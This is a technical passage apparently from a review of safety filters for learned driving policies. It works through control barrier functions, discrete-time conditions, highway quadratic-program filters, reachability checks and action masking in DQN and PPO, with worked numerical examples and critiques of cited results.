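As an example, let the ego vehicle drive at 30 m/s, 50 m behind a leader at 25 m/s, with b = 8 m/s². Then h = 50 + 625/16 − 900/16 ≈ 32.8 m. The limit on acceleration depends strongly on γ:

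| γ (1/s) | Time in which h may halve (s) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) | Smallest gap for steady following at 30 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | −8 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | −3.6 | 60 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 9.5 | 15 |

With γ = 1, the policy may still accelerate gently. With γ = 0.5, it has to brake at 3.6 m/s² or harder in the same situation. With γ = 2, the acceleration limit is higher than an ordinary car can reach, so the filter does not yet intervene. Setting γ to zero would force the ego vehicle to brake fully all the time, which is why the older rule was too strict.

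The last column follows from the same formula. When both vehicles drive at the same speed, h equals the gap, and the filter permits u = 0 only if d ≥ v/γ. The ego vehicle therefore keeps a time headway of at least 1/γ seconds. A designer can choose γ by deciding how closely the vehicle should follow. For example, γ = 0.5 gives the two-second rule.

The choice of γ also determines how the vehicle brakes in an emergency. Suppose γ = 1 and the vehicle is 30 m behind the leader, with both travelling at 30 m/s. The leader then brakes fully while the policy keeps commanding acceleration. The filter applies no braking at first, nearly 5 m/s² after one second and about 7 m/s² after three. After five seconds, the ego vehicle has almost stopped, about 0.2 m behind the leader. A larger γ would delay the braking and make it more abrupt. Every positive γ preserves the guarantee in this idealised model,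 but a real car that brakes late has less room for errors in its sensors or brakes.

A margin of 0.2 m is too small in practice, so designers subtract a standstill distance from the gap. They can allow for a reaction time δ by subtracting vδ from h as well. The function remains a valid barrier because full braking then makes h grow. In the example, a reaction time of 0.32 s reduces h to 23.2 m, and the limit for γ = 1 drops from 0.75 to −1.7 m/s², so the policy now has to brake.

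The worst-case assumption about the leader also makes the filter more restrictive. With γ = 1, the filter permits only 0.75 m/s², but it could permit 7.4 m/s² if the leader were known to be holding its speed. Using the leader's measured acceleration to set the limit is sound in theory, since the filter can tighten the limit the moment the leader brakes. But this requires an accurate measurement and a fast response, whereas the worst-case limit requires only the gap and the two speeds.

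If the leader is much faster than the ego vehicle, h can be positive even when d is negative, which would mean that the vehicles overlap. A vehicle that starts behind the leader can't get into such a state, because it would have to be the faster of the two to close the gap, and h would then be negative at contact. The 2016 paper accounts for this in its barrier. With equal brakes and no headway, its simpler barrier is the h above when the ego vehicle is faster and just the gap otherwise. It also covers unequal brakes, including the case in which the vehicles would collide before either has stopped.

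### Why the gap alone makes a poor barrier

The bare gap is a poor choice for h, even though a collision happens exactly when it reaches zero. Its rate of change, v_lead − v, doesn't contain the ego vehicle's acceleration, so in any given state the filter can only approve every action or reject every action. At a gap of 50 m and speeds of 30 and 25 m/s, the barrier condition with γ = 1 is −5 ≥ −50, which is true whether the policy brakes or accelerates. At a gap of 15 m and speeds of 30 and 10 m/s, it is −20 ≥ −15, which is false whatever the policy does.

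The relative degree of h is the number of times we have to differentiate h before the control appears. The stopping-distance barrier has relative degree one because it contains the ego vehicle's speed, whose derivative is acceleration. The gap alone has relative degree two.

A high-order control barrier function deals with this by applying the condition twice. The designer defines a second function

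ψ = dh/dt + γ₁h

and makes the filter enforce dψ/dt ≥ −γ₂ψ. If ψ starts at or above zero, it stays there. Then dh/dt ≥ −γ₁h also holds at all times, and h stays at or above zero as well. For the gap behind a leader with constant speed, ψ = v_lead − v + γ₁d, and the limit on acceleration is

u ≤ γ₁(v_lead − v) + γ₂ψ.

This solves the problem of the missing control but doesn't account for limited brakes. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s, 15 m behind a leader at 15 m/s, and γ₁ = γ₂ = 1. Then ψ = −15 + 15 = 0, so the state is just within the safe set, and the filter requires u ≤ −15 m/s². A car limited to braking at 8 m/s² can't do this, so the quadratic program has no solution. Full braking would still avoid a collision if the leader holds its speed, because the cars' speeds would match after the gap shrinks by 15²/16 ≈ 14.1 m, leaving about 0.9 m.

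Changing γ₂ makes no difference here because ψ is zero. Lowering γ₁ helps, since the deceleration required at ψ = 0 is γ₁ times the closing speed. With γ₁ = 0.53, the required deceleration stays below 8 m/s² for closing speeds up to 15 m/s. But at 15 m/s, the ego vehicle must then be at least 28 m away, twice the distance that full braking needs. The state in the example no longer counts as safe, so the filter would have had to act earlier.

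If the leader may also brake at b, no choice of constants works. The limit becomes u ≤ −b + γ₁(v_lead − v) + γ₂ψ, and at ψ = 0 the ego vehicle would have to brake harder than b whenever it is closing in. The stopping-distance barrier avoids this because it includes both vehicles' braking distances.

Ames, Xu and colleagues recognised this conflict early. They warned that their own construction for functions of higher relative degree may fail when the controls are limited, and left that case open. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) proposes penalising the functions that replace γ₁h and γ₂ψ, and tests this on cruise control. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) accommodates control limits that change over time, as a car's braking limit does when the road gets wet. Its adaptive barriers also make the filter less cautious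 in a cruise-control example.

### Deciding at fixed intervals

So far, the filter has been able to adjust the acceleration at every instant. A computer instead chooses an action and holds it until the next decision, Δt seconds later. The condition then has to compare h at successive decisions:

h(next) ≥ (1 − γΔt)·h(now).

The factor 1 − γΔt must not be negative, because with a negative factor the condition would permit a negative h at the next step. This requires γ ≤ 1/Δt, so γ can be at most 10 with ten decisions a second and at most 1 with one decision a second.

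Many papers write γ for the whole product γΔt, which lies between 0 and 1 and has no unit. Cavorsi, Khajenejad and colleagues (2020), in *Tractable Compositions of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, set it to 1, which reduces the condition to h(next) ≥ 0. They prove that the vehicle can be kept in the safe set forever if and only if every safe state has an allowed control that satisfies this condition. Any smaller value rules out some safe actions. They regard the extra term that a smaller value adds as a leftover from the continuous-time theory, although they accept that it may help when the model is slightly wrong. In cruise control, the term also spreads the braking over more time.

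The stopping-distance barrier h also works with discrete time steps. If the leader brakes at b during a step, h falls by exactly (1 + u/b) times the distance the ego vehicle travels. Full braking (u = −b) reduces this drop to zero, so a safe action always exists.

However, using the continuous-time limit at long intervals can be dangerous. In the example with γ = 1, the limit was 0.75 m/s². If the ego vehicle holds this acceleration for 0.1 s while the leader brakes fully, h is only 4 mm below the value the discrete condition requires. If it holds the acceleration for a full second, h drops to −0.4 m, and the ego vehicle can no longer stop in time. The discrete condition would have prevented the collision by limiting the acceleration to about 0.66 m/s².

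The discrete condition is also harder to use when there are several controls. The filter evaluates h at a future state that depends on u, so even when the vehicle's motion is linear in u, the constraint generally no longer is. Cavorsi and colleagues identify a class of barriers for which it stays linear. For lane keeping, however, their program also had to choose between different formulas for h, which made it harder to solve than the original quadratic program.

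### Learning to follow behind a filter

A real vehicle's response to its pedals varies with load, slope and tyres, and other drivers don't follow a known equation. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, by Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), combines a rough model with a correction learned from data. The correction comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function and the uncertainty of that estimate at each state. The filter computes the next value of h from the corrected model, subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty, and applies the discrete barrier condition to the result. As the vehicle gathers data, the uncertainty shrinks and the filter becomes less cautious.

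The test used a simulated chain of five cars. The policy controlled the fourth car's acceleration and received a reward for saving fuel, with a penalty for coming within 3 m of the car in front or behind. The filter enforced a hard minimum distance of 2 m. Its model left out the fourth car's drag and used wrong values for how strongly the other drivers reacted. The simulation also added random noise to every car's acceleration.

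Cheng and colleagues trained policies with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO, and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which also handles continuous actions. Without the filter, almost all trials had collisions, even late in training. With it, no car came closer than 2 m to another in any trial. The filter also helped TRPO learn faster and reach a better result. DDPG failed to find a good policy either way, but the filter still prevented collisions, as it should if safety doesn't depend on what the policy has learned.

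Learning was faster partly because of how Cheng and colleagues used the filter's corrections. If a policy proposes a dangerous acceleration and the filter changes it, the reward reflects an action that the policy did not choose. They therefore trained a second neural network to reproduce the filter's past corrections and added its output to the policy's proposal before filtering. Learning then continued from the action the vehicle had carried out. In a separate task, balancing a pendulum, the filter intervened constantly at first and not at all by the end of training.

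These results are weaker evidence for real cars than they appear. The appendix lists accelerations of up to 100 m/s² in either direction, about ten times gravity, so the simulation hardly tested the limits of real brakes. Cheng and colleagues also assume that the designer already has a safe set in which the vehicle can remain, and they acknowledge that finding one is difficult. If no control satisfies the constraint, their program allows the smallest possible violation. The guarantee is also probabilistic. A margin of two standard deviations covers the true motion with about 95% confidence at a single state, but a drive passes through thousands of states, and the margin has to be wide enough for all of them.

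In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer take the allowed actions from a machine-checked proof. They model the vehicle as a program that repeatedly picks a control action, after which the vehicle moves according to differential equations. Using the theorem prover KeYmaera X, they prove that every possible run of this program is safe. The program may allow several actions at each step, such as accelerating or coasting, so the proof covers all of them and leaves the learner to find the best one.

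The tool ModelPlex then turns the proof into two tests that the car can run while driving. The controller monitor checks whether the proof permits an action in the current state. The model monitor checks whether the last movement matched the equations. For instance, if a car accelerated at A for t seconds, its speed should have risen by At. At each step, the learner chooses only from actions that pass the controller monitor, which is a form of action masking. Fulton and Platzer prove that the car stays safe during and after learning as long as every movement passes the model monitor.

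If the model monitor fails, the algorithm lifts the mask and allows any action, because the proof no longer applies and an action it forbids may be the right one. The algorithm also rewards returning to states where the model is accurate. In preliminary experiments with a simple model of cruise control, the mask helped the learner find safe policies sooner, and the added reward reduced the number of unsafe states when the model was wrong. Lifting the mask is a questionable response for a car on a public road, because it removes the safety guarantee when the learner has the least reliable information about its surroundings. The model monitor is still valuable, since an ordinary barrier filter keeps using its equations even when the car no longer moves as they predict.

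More recent research has tried to work without a known model or barrier. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) reports a decisive shift since 2017 towards methods that learn without a model of the system. It lists two open problems for filters that enforce a barrier strictly. The first is that in some states no action satisfies the constraint, as happened with the gap barrier above. The second is deadlock, in which the system stays safe but stops making progress.

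Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) learn both the model and the barrier in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their system uses a sensor to label nearby states as safe or unsafe and trains a neural network h to match the labels. It then plans several steps ahead with the learned model and discards any plan that breaks the barrier condition. In simulation, it outperformed the methods they compared it with.

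They also bound the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps, assuming that the barrier condition holds on average at each step. Suppose that h starts at 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, may shrink by 1% per step, and varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 100 steps, an earlier theorem that allows for the largest conceivable jump in h gives an upper bound of 63%. The new bound takes into account that large jumps are rare, and is about 0.5% if the disturbances follow a normal distribution. However, at ten decisions a second, 100 steps last only ten seconds, and a car would need a far smaller probability over thousands of hours.

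## Filtering steering and acceleration on highways

On a highway, the policy controls both steering and acceleration, and the filter must account for several vehicles at once. Braking for a slow car ahead can bring the ego vehicle too close to the car behind. Swerving can take the ego vehicle out of its lane, and braking while swerving can exceed the grip of its tyres. Wang put all these limits into one quadratic program and tested the filter with a learned policy in two kinds of simulated traffic.

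### A vehicle model in lane coordinates

Highway rules refer to lanes, so Wang describes the ego vehicle's position relative to its lane. The state has four parts: the distance s along the lane's centre line, the sideways offset d from that line, the angle θ between the vehicle's heading and the lane, and the speed v. The policy controls the acceleration a and the yaw rate ω, which is how fast the heading turns. On a straight road,

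ds/dt = v cos θ, dd/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = ω, dv/dt = a.

On a bend, the equations for s and θ also include the lane's curvature. Engineers call the model a kinematic single-track model because it replaces each pair of wheels with one wheel in the middle.

Both controls enter these equations linearly, as a quadratic program requires, but only because the steering control is the yaw rate. If it were the front-wheel angle, it would appear inside sines and tangents, and finding the closest safe action would be much harder.

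### One quadratic program for all the limits

The quadratic program has the same objective as in cruise control, but u now contains both the yaw rate and the acceleration, and the constraints take the form Au ≤ b. Each limit supplies one row of A and one entry of b. In a plot of acceleration against yaw rate, the boundary of each limit is a straight line, and the controls it allows lie on one side. The controls that satisfy every limit form a polygon, and the filter picks the point in it closest to the controls the policy proposed.

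| Limit | What must stay at or above zero | What it mainly restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Gap minus the ego vehicle's safe following distance | Accelerating |
| Vehicle behind | Gap minus that vehicle's safe following distance | Braking |
| Car cutting in illegally from the left or right | Sideways distance to it | Turning towards it |
| Left and right edges | Sideways distance to the edge of the lane or road | Turning towards the edge |
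| Speed | Speed limit minus v, and v itself | Accelerating, and braking at standstill |
| Tyre grip | Greatest possible acceleration minus √(a² + (vω)²) | Combining braking and turning |

For the vehicle ahead, h is the stopping-distance barrier from cruise control. The sideways distances need a high-order barrier because the yaw rate changes the heading, which then changes the position. This barrier limits sideways speed. With Wang's default of γ = 3 per second, a vehicle 0.5 m from the edge may drift towards it at no more than 1.5 m/s. For a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s, that is a heading of just under 3°.

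The edge limits also allow the ego vehicle to change lanes only into a safe gap. If there is one, the filter sets the limits at the edge of the road. Otherwise it sets them at the edge of the current lane, so the ego vehicle has to stay in that lane.

Tyre grip directly limits the controls. If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total and the vehicle brakes at 6 m/s², only 5.3 m/s² remains for turning. The permitted combinations form a circle, which a quadratic program with linear constraints can't represent, so Wang replaces it with a 16-sided polygon inside the circle. If the sides are equal, the polygon excludes at most 2% of the available grip.

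The limit for the vehicle ahead contains the acceleration but not the yaw rate, so the filter can respond to a slow vehicle ahead only by braking. It won't swerve into a free lane unless the policy outputs that maneuver.

### When two limits conflict

Several barriers, each valid on its own, can together leave the vehicle without a permitted action. Suppose every vehicle can brake at 8 m/s². The ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, 20 m behind a leader at 25 m/s and 15 m ahead of a follower at 33 m/s. Both gaps exceed the safe distance, by 2.8 m in front and 3.2 m behind. But with γ = 3, the limit for the leader requires braking at 5.75 m/s² or harder, while the limit for the follower permits no more than 1.75 m/s², even if the follower only holds its speed, so no acceleration satisfies both.

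Wang resolves this by relaxing the limit for the follower, because traffic law makes that driver responsible for the gap. The ego vehicle may then enter the follower's safe distance but must still avoid a collision. This priority is sensible, but it means that the separate barriers together don't prove that the program always has a solution.

### Where the model is simpler than the road

Wang sets the reaction time to zero and assumes that the ego vehicle and its leader can brake equally hard. The safe distance between two vehicles at the same speed is then zero, and only the barrier condition keeps them apart. As in cruise control, the smallest headway for steady following is 1/γ, which is a third of a second here, or 10 m at 30 m/s.

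That leaves little room for error. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle manages only 7 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 8 m more to stop. A delay of 0.1 s adds another 3 m, and the vehicles collide. The tests were unlikely to reveal this because the simulated ego vehicle carried out its commands without delay.

The bound for cars that cut in is weaker still. Wang assumes that such a car holds its speed and turns as sharply as it can, but calls this bound "not formally correct", since the sharpest turn isn't always the most dangerous one. Wang argues that legal safety is unaffected because the bound applies only to drivers who are breaking the rules. This is true, but it means that the filter has no proven response to an illegal cut-in.

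The paper also leaves open whether the invariance proof covers the switch between lane and road edges. The proof requires h to change smoothly, but h jumps when the edge moves by a whole lane. If a fast car approaches in the new lane while the ego vehicle is halfway across the line, the edge can jump back and suddenly leave the ego vehicle outside the safe set.

### Results in recorded and interactive traffic

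The recorded traffic came from highD, a collection of 16.5 hours of drone footage from six places on German highways. Wang cut it into 3,000 scenarios of 40 seconds, removed one randomly chosen car from each, and gave the ego vehicle that car's starting state and destination. Wang trained the policies with PPO on 70% of the scenarios, then tested them on the rest and in SUMO, a traffic simulator in which other vehicles react to the ego vehicle.

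| Traffic | Policy | Collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highD | No filter | 3.07% | 0.70% | 83.4% |
| highD | Filter | 0% | 0% | 93.2% |
| highD | Filter, with a penalty for corrections in training | 0% | 0% | 88.1% |
| SUMO | No filter | 0.89% | 0.04% | 88.0% |
| SUMO | Filter | 0% | 0% | 68.8% |
| SUMO | Filter, with a penalty for corrections in training | 0% | 0% | 82.4% |

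The filter prevented every collision in both settings. On highD it also raised the share of goals reached by nearly 10 percentage points. Preventing crashes accounts for less than 4 of these points. The rest came from a drop in runs where the ego vehicle ran out of time, from about 13% to about 7%. Wang's explanation is that a policy with a filter can focus on reaching the goal because it doesn't also have to learn to avoid collisions.

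In SUMO, however, the filtered policy reached its goal 19 percentage points less often than the unfiltered one. Since it never crashed or left the road, it must have run out of time in the 31% of runs where it didn't reach the goal. Wang doesn't explain the drop, so the reasons that follow are inferences.

One likely reason is that the ego vehicle has a route that stays open in highD, but not necessarily in SUMO. The other vehicles in highD repeat their recorded movements, so the space that the removed car occupied stays open all the way to its destination, and the ego vehicle only has to follow the route a human driver took. In SUMO, other vehicles can close a gap, and the filter forbids a lane change until there is a safe distance ahead and behind. An unfiltered policy can move into a smaller gap and rely on the car behind to brake. This would also explain why the unfiltered policy crashed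 less than a third as often in SUMO as in highD.

But the filter's strictness can't explain most of the drop. The policy trained with a penalty for corrections used the same filter and reached 82.4% of its goals in SUMO, less than 6 points below the unfiltered policy. The other 14 points must come from what the first policy had learned. It probably relied on the filter to correct its poor proposals, which worked in the recorded traffic from training but not among vehicles that reacted to it.

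### Checking a whole manoeuvre

A barrier filter looks only at the present state and at how fast each margin is shrinking. Wang and Althoff developed a layer that checks the next two seconds of driving instead. Their policy proposes a sequence of controls for that period, and every 0.4 seconds the layer projects it onto the closest safe sequence:

1. It applies set-based prediction to the other road users.
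2. It computes a set of invariably safe states for the end of the two seconds.
3. It works out where the ego vehicle could go, removes the places that others could occupy, and looks for corridors that lead into the safe set.
4. It finds the motion along the lane that stays closest to the policy's proposal, and then does the same for the sideways motion.

The last step solves two quadratic programs one after the other, which keeps the calculation manageable but can miss a solution. In 1.1% of the test scenarios, the program for sideways motion had no solution at the start, although a different speed profile might have allowed one. The safe set also has to be convex, meaning it has no dents, so the layer trims it with a straight line. Trimming keeps about 92% of the set's area and takes 2 milliseconds, compared with 186 for a general-purpose method.

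Wang and Althoff compared the two approaches by using each to filter random actions on highD with planning horizons of 0.04, 0.4, 1.2, 2 and 4 seconds. Their layer had no unsafe runs at any horizon. With the barrier filter, the share of unsafe runs rose as the horizon grew.

The barrier filter was designed for the shortest of these horizons. Its constraints are linear only if the current state is known, so it chooses controls for a single step of 0.04 seconds and then measures again. For longer horizons, Wang and Althoff solved the program repeatedly, using the vehicle model to estimate the state at each later step. If the filter solves the steps in order, its first action is the same for every horizon. Longer horizons could then cause more accidents only if the ego vehicle carried out later actions without measuring the traffic again. The filter's lane-based prediction is poorly suited to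 acting without new measurements because it misses legal lane changes.

The experiment therefore fairly tests whether this filter can serve as a planner, and shows that it cannot. This matters because real vehicles often plan ahead to allow for computing time. However, the experiment doesn't fairly test the filter as Wang designed it, with a new measurement 25 times a second. Wang and Althoff also list the barrier filter's guarantee as lasting one time step. A valid barrier would give a guarantee without a time limit, but the shorter one is reasonable here because nobody has proved that Wang's constraints can always be satisfied together.

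The prototype of the reachability layer is too slow to run in real time. It took 473 milliseconds on average to compute a plan, but the vehicle needed a new one every 400. A simulation can be paused until the plan is ready, but a real car moving at 30 m/s would travel 14 m in those 473 milliseconds. Predicting the other vehicles alone took 185 milliseconds. Wang and Althoff expect to save time by removing the Python parts of the prototype. They give no computing time for the barrier filter, but it should be much faster because its optimization problem has only two unknowns and about two dozen constraints.

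In 16.5% of the 2,816 scenarios, the reachability layer could not find a safe motion along the lane even at the start. The scenarios came from real traffic on German highways, so the human drivers were probably following more closely than the layer allows. Wang and Althoff removed the failed scenarios before training, but a car on the road would have to handle such situations, perhaps by braking gently until the gap was large enough.

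### Choosing between braking and steering

A filter that can steer around an obstacle avoids some crashes that braking can't prevent. Nageshrao, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *Robust AI Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles*, built one at Ford. Every second, their policy, a variant of DQN, chooses one of 12 manoeuvres, each of which combines one of four levels of acceleration or braking with keeping or changing lane. A conventional controller turns the manoeuvre into steering and pedal commands, which the filter corrects ten times a second.

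To choose a response to a threat, the filter compares the room needed for braking with the room needed for steering. At a closing speed v_R, these distances are

d_brake = v_R²/(2a_brake) and d_steer = v_R·√(2w/a_side),

where a_brake is the maximum deceleration, a_side the maximum sideways acceleration, and w the sideways distance required to pass, 3.15 m between the centres of the vehicles. The braking distance grows with the square of the closing speed, while the steering distance grows only in proportion to it. If both accelerations can reach 8 m/s², the distances are equal at about 14 m/s. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, braking takes 25 m and steering 18 m. The filter brakes at low closing speeds, steers at high ones and does both in the most urgent cases.

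To steer, the filter solves one quadratic program for passing on the left and another for passing on the right, then picks the side that changes the steering less. To avoid switching back and forth, it keeps its previous choice unless the other side's objective value is less than half as large. A third program handles braking. If two vehicles require steering in opposite directions, the filter replaces sideways limits with braking limits one at a time until the conflict disappears. It can let the car leave the road briefly if nothing else would avoid a collision.

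Nageshrao and colleagues compared this filter with an earlier one based on fixed rules. In their example, the ego vehicle and another car are travelling at 70 mph (31 m/s) when the policy starts a lane change. Two seconds later, the other car brakes at 0.35 g for three seconds. The rule-based filter reacts too late and the cars collide, while the barrier filter responds in time. In training, the policy learned faster and earned more reward with the barrier filter than without one.

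This evidence is more limited than Wang's because it consists of selected scenarios and learning curves, without a collision rate over a set of test drives. The barrier for the vehicle ahead requires a gap of 6 m plus one second of travel. It has the same weakness as the first headway barrier for cruise control. It can require more braking than the car can produce, in which case the filter brakes as hard as possible.

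### Building every limit on the same escape manoeuvre

*Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (Squires, Odom and Kira, 2025) offers a way to prevent conflicts between limits. It starts from an escape manoeuvre in which the ego vehicle brakes at a fixed rate and straightens up until it is parallel to the road. For the lane edges, for example, the barrier function h is the smallest margin the vehicle would have during this manoeuvre if it began now. If h is positive, the vehicle can stay within the edges by carrying out the manoeuvre.

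They then combine the limits logically. The ego vehicle must obey the speed limit and stay on the road. It must also satisfy at least one of the following:

- It stays in the first lane, at a safe distance from the leader there.
- It stays in the second lane, at a safe distance from the leader there.
- It keeps a safe distance from both leaders, and may then change lanes.

Combining two constraints with "and" means taking the smaller of their functions, and combining them with "or" means taking the larger. Squires and colleagues prove that the smaller of two barriers is itself a barrier if, in every state, a single action satisfies both. Here the escape manoeuvre provides that action.

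Their model uses the angle of the front wheels as a control, so finding the closest safe action is no longer a quadratic program. They tried three substitutes in simulation. The most elaborate one trains a neural network to suggest a safe action close to the policy's and then searches for a better one. A simpler substitute searches only between the policy's action and the escape manoeuvre. The simplest one carries out the manoeuvre whenever the policy's action fails the safety check.

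None of the three versions with a barrier produced an unsafe episode in training, whereas every method without one did. The policy earned the most reward with the neural network version. But the simplest version earned as much as the best method without a barrier, and it trained three times as fast as the neural network version. Changing the policy's action as little as possible may therefore matter less than it seems, at least if the policy trains with the filter and can learn to avoid interventions.

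The method works partly because the traffic is simple. Each lane has one leader, and the proof assumes that neither leader turns or leaves its lane. No vehicles are behind the ego vehicle, so braking never conflicts with another limit. With a fast follower, as in the earlier example, a manoeuvre that satisfies the limit for the leader could violate the one for the follower.

### Barriers inside a planner

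Another option is to build barriers into the planner from the start. *LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small language model with 135 million parameters as the policy. Its input is a text description of the traffic, and its output is a decision to keep the lane or move left or right. PPO trains only the model's last layer and the small networks attached to it. A model predictive controller then plans ten steps of 0.2 seconds, with discrete barrier conditions on the distances to other vehicles.

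Shu and colleagues keep the planning problem solvable by adding slack variables, which let a plan violate a barrier condition in return for a penalty. They tested the system in the simulator highway-env, with 100 one-minute runs at each of three traffic densities. A run succeeded if there was no collision and the planner always found a solution.

| System | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Dense traffic |
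|---|---|---|---|
| LA-RL | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| PPO with an attention network | 94% | 22% | 2% |
| Older barrier planner without slack (SO-DM) | 32% | 3% | 0% |

The improvement is large and didn't come from timid driving. In light traffic, LA-RL changed lanes nearly four times a minute, while the PPO policy with the attention network almost never did. The whole system takes about 0.03 seconds per decision, so a language model of this size is fast enough for driving. On wider roads with different traffic, LA-RL succeeded in 97.5%, 92.5% and 80% of 30-second runs.

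Shu and colleagues attribute the older planner's failures mainly to its lack of slack, which often left it without a solution or unable to slow down in time. But too much slack also did harm, since success on the wider roads fell to 90%, 87.5% and 77.5% when they reduced the penalty for using it.

The barrier condition is a soft constraint, because the planner can violate it for a penalty, even though the paper's full title includes the phrase "safety guarantees". The barriers are also weak. The one for the vehicle ahead is another headway barrier, and its condition allows h to fall by 80% in a single step. The planner can therefore brake very late, which may explain some of the failures in dense traffic. In those tests, 16 of the 100 runs failed, or at least one for every six minutes of driving.

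## Masking unsafe lane changes

The filters for steering and acceleration correct an action after the policy proposes it. If the policy instead chooses among whole manoeuvres, such as moving one lane to the left, there are few enough options for the safety layer to check them all beforehand. The layer can then mask the manoeuvres that fail, and the policy chooses from the rest.

Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues applied this idea to highways in *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing using reinforcement learning* (2018). Yan, Cui and colleagues used the method as a baseline in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026). They describe it as testing the actions in descending order of estimated value and carrying out the first one that passes. This selects the same action as masking every failed action would, usually with fewer checks.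 In their 2020 paper on lane changing, Krasowski and colleagues noted that restricting the policy to safe actions no longer guarantees safety if every action fails, so they added a verified cruise controller as a fallback.

### How a mask enters the learner

Suppose the ego vehicle is in the middle lane and chooses among four manoeuvres: changing left, changing right, keeping its lane, and staying in the lane under a safe cruise controller. A fast car is approaching in the left lane, so the change to the left fails the check. With invented values, the mask works like this:

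| Manoeuvre | Verified | Q-value | Q-value after masking | Probability in PPO | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change left | No | 9 | −∞ | 0.50 | 0 |
| Change right | Yes | 4 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Keep lane | Yes | 7 | 7 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Safe cruise control | Yes | 5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

A DQN picks the action with the highest Q-value. If that action is an unsafe left lane change, the mask removes it and the DQN picks the highest-valued action that remains, such as keeping its lane. During training, a DQN also picks some actions at random to explore, and these must come from the actions verified as safe too.

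The mask should also apply during learning. After each step, a DQN moves its estimate for the action it took towards r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. If the table describes that next state, the reward is 1 and γ = 0.9, then the target is 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 without the mask and 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3 with it. The unmasked target includes the value of a lane change that the layer won't allow, and since the vehicle never makes that change in this state, experience can't correct the error. Yan and colleagues credit Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) with building hard constraints into the Q-learning update, which worked better in their tests than adding penalties to the reward or limiting expected cost.

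In PPO, the mask renormalises the probabilities as before, here by dividing the probabilities of verified actions by 0.50. Krasowski and colleagues do this indirectly. Their program adds random noise to the logarithm of each action's probability and picks the action with the highest sum. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to drawing each action with its own probability. The mask sets the sum for each unverified action to −∞, so the program never picks one and draws the remaining actions with their renormalised probabilities.

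### Does masking leave PPO's objective unchanged?

Krasowski and colleagues argue that masking affects neither PPO's objective nor its gradient. They reason that the vehicle only takes verified actions and that the mask does not change their probabilities. But renormalisation does change these probabilities, and in the table it doubles all three.

This matters because PPO works with a ratio, the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's. It clips the ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, which removes the incentive to move further from the old policy. If Z is the total probability of the verified actions before masking, then

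masked ratio = unmasked ratio × Z_old / Z_new.

The two ratios are equal only if Z stays the same during the update, which it generally doesn't. Suppose training on other situations raises the probability of changing left in this state from 0.50 to 0.65. The other three probabilities fall proportionally, to 0.07, 0.21 and 0.07. The unmasked ratio for keeping the lane is 0.21/0.30 = 0.7, so the policy appears to have become much less likely to keep the lane. But after masking, the probability is 0.21/0.35 = 0.60, as before, and the true ratio is 1. If keeping the lane had turned out worse than expected, PPO with the unmasked ratio would stop discouraging it, even though the vehicle's behaviour in this state had not changed.

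The claim is partly defensible. For each action, the gradients of the masked and unmasked log-probabilities differ by the gradient of log Z, which is the same for every verified action in that state. PPO multiplies each gradient by the action's advantage, which is how much better the action did than the policy's average. If the advantages are exact, they average to zero over the masked policy's choices, and the extra term cancels. An implementation that left out the mask would therefore start each update in the right direction on average. The agreement doesn't last, because the advantages are only estimates and PPO takes many steps on the same batch of experience.

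They also argue that the mask leaves the value function's loss unchanged because a state's value does not depend on the action. The formula for the loss does stay the same, but the mask changes the values themselves. A state's value is the expected reward from that state onward, which is lower when the vehicle may not overtake.

Masking works with PPO if the program uses renormalised probabilities throughout. It has to store the mask with each action and apply that mask when computing both the old and new probabilities. If the objective includes a bonus for varied behaviour, the bonus should count only verified actions. At least one action must remain unmasked, because otherwise the probabilities would sum to zero and couldn't be renormalised. None of this affects the safety guarantee, because the vehicle can't select a masked action, however poorly the policy learns.

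### Verifying a whole manoeuvre

The policy in the 2020 paper receives 16 numbers. They describe the distances and relative speeds of six surrounding vehicles within 150 m, the ego vehicle's own speed and acceleration, and its distance from the goal along and across the road. Before the policy chooses, the layer builds the mask in five steps:

1. It rules out lane changes that would leave the road.
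2. For each remaining manoeuvre, a planner generates trajectories of up to 2.7 seconds with different durations, final speeds and sideways offsets. It discards those that the vehicle cannot physically follow and selects the best of the others by a cost function. A lane change takes two seconds.
3. It appends full braking to the end of the trajectory.
4. It uses set-based prediction to compute where the other vehicles could be in each time interval.
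5. If the ego vehicle's path overlaps none of these areas, the manoeuvre's entry in the mask is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

If every entry is 0, the safe cruise controller takes over as a fallback. In this design, it isn't a regular option for the policy.

The ego vehicle never carries out the braking added in step 3, which only tests whether the trajectory ends in an invariably safe state.

The mask can be stricter than necessary because the layer tests only the chosen trajectory, not other ways to make the lane change. If the planner selects a trajectory for its low cost before the safety check, as the paper describes, the layer may reject a lane change that would have passed at a lower speed. In the tests, the policy also had to finish any lane change it started. Because the vehicle couldn't turn back if something unexpected happened, the initial approval had to cover the entire movement into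 the new lane.

### Results on recorded highways

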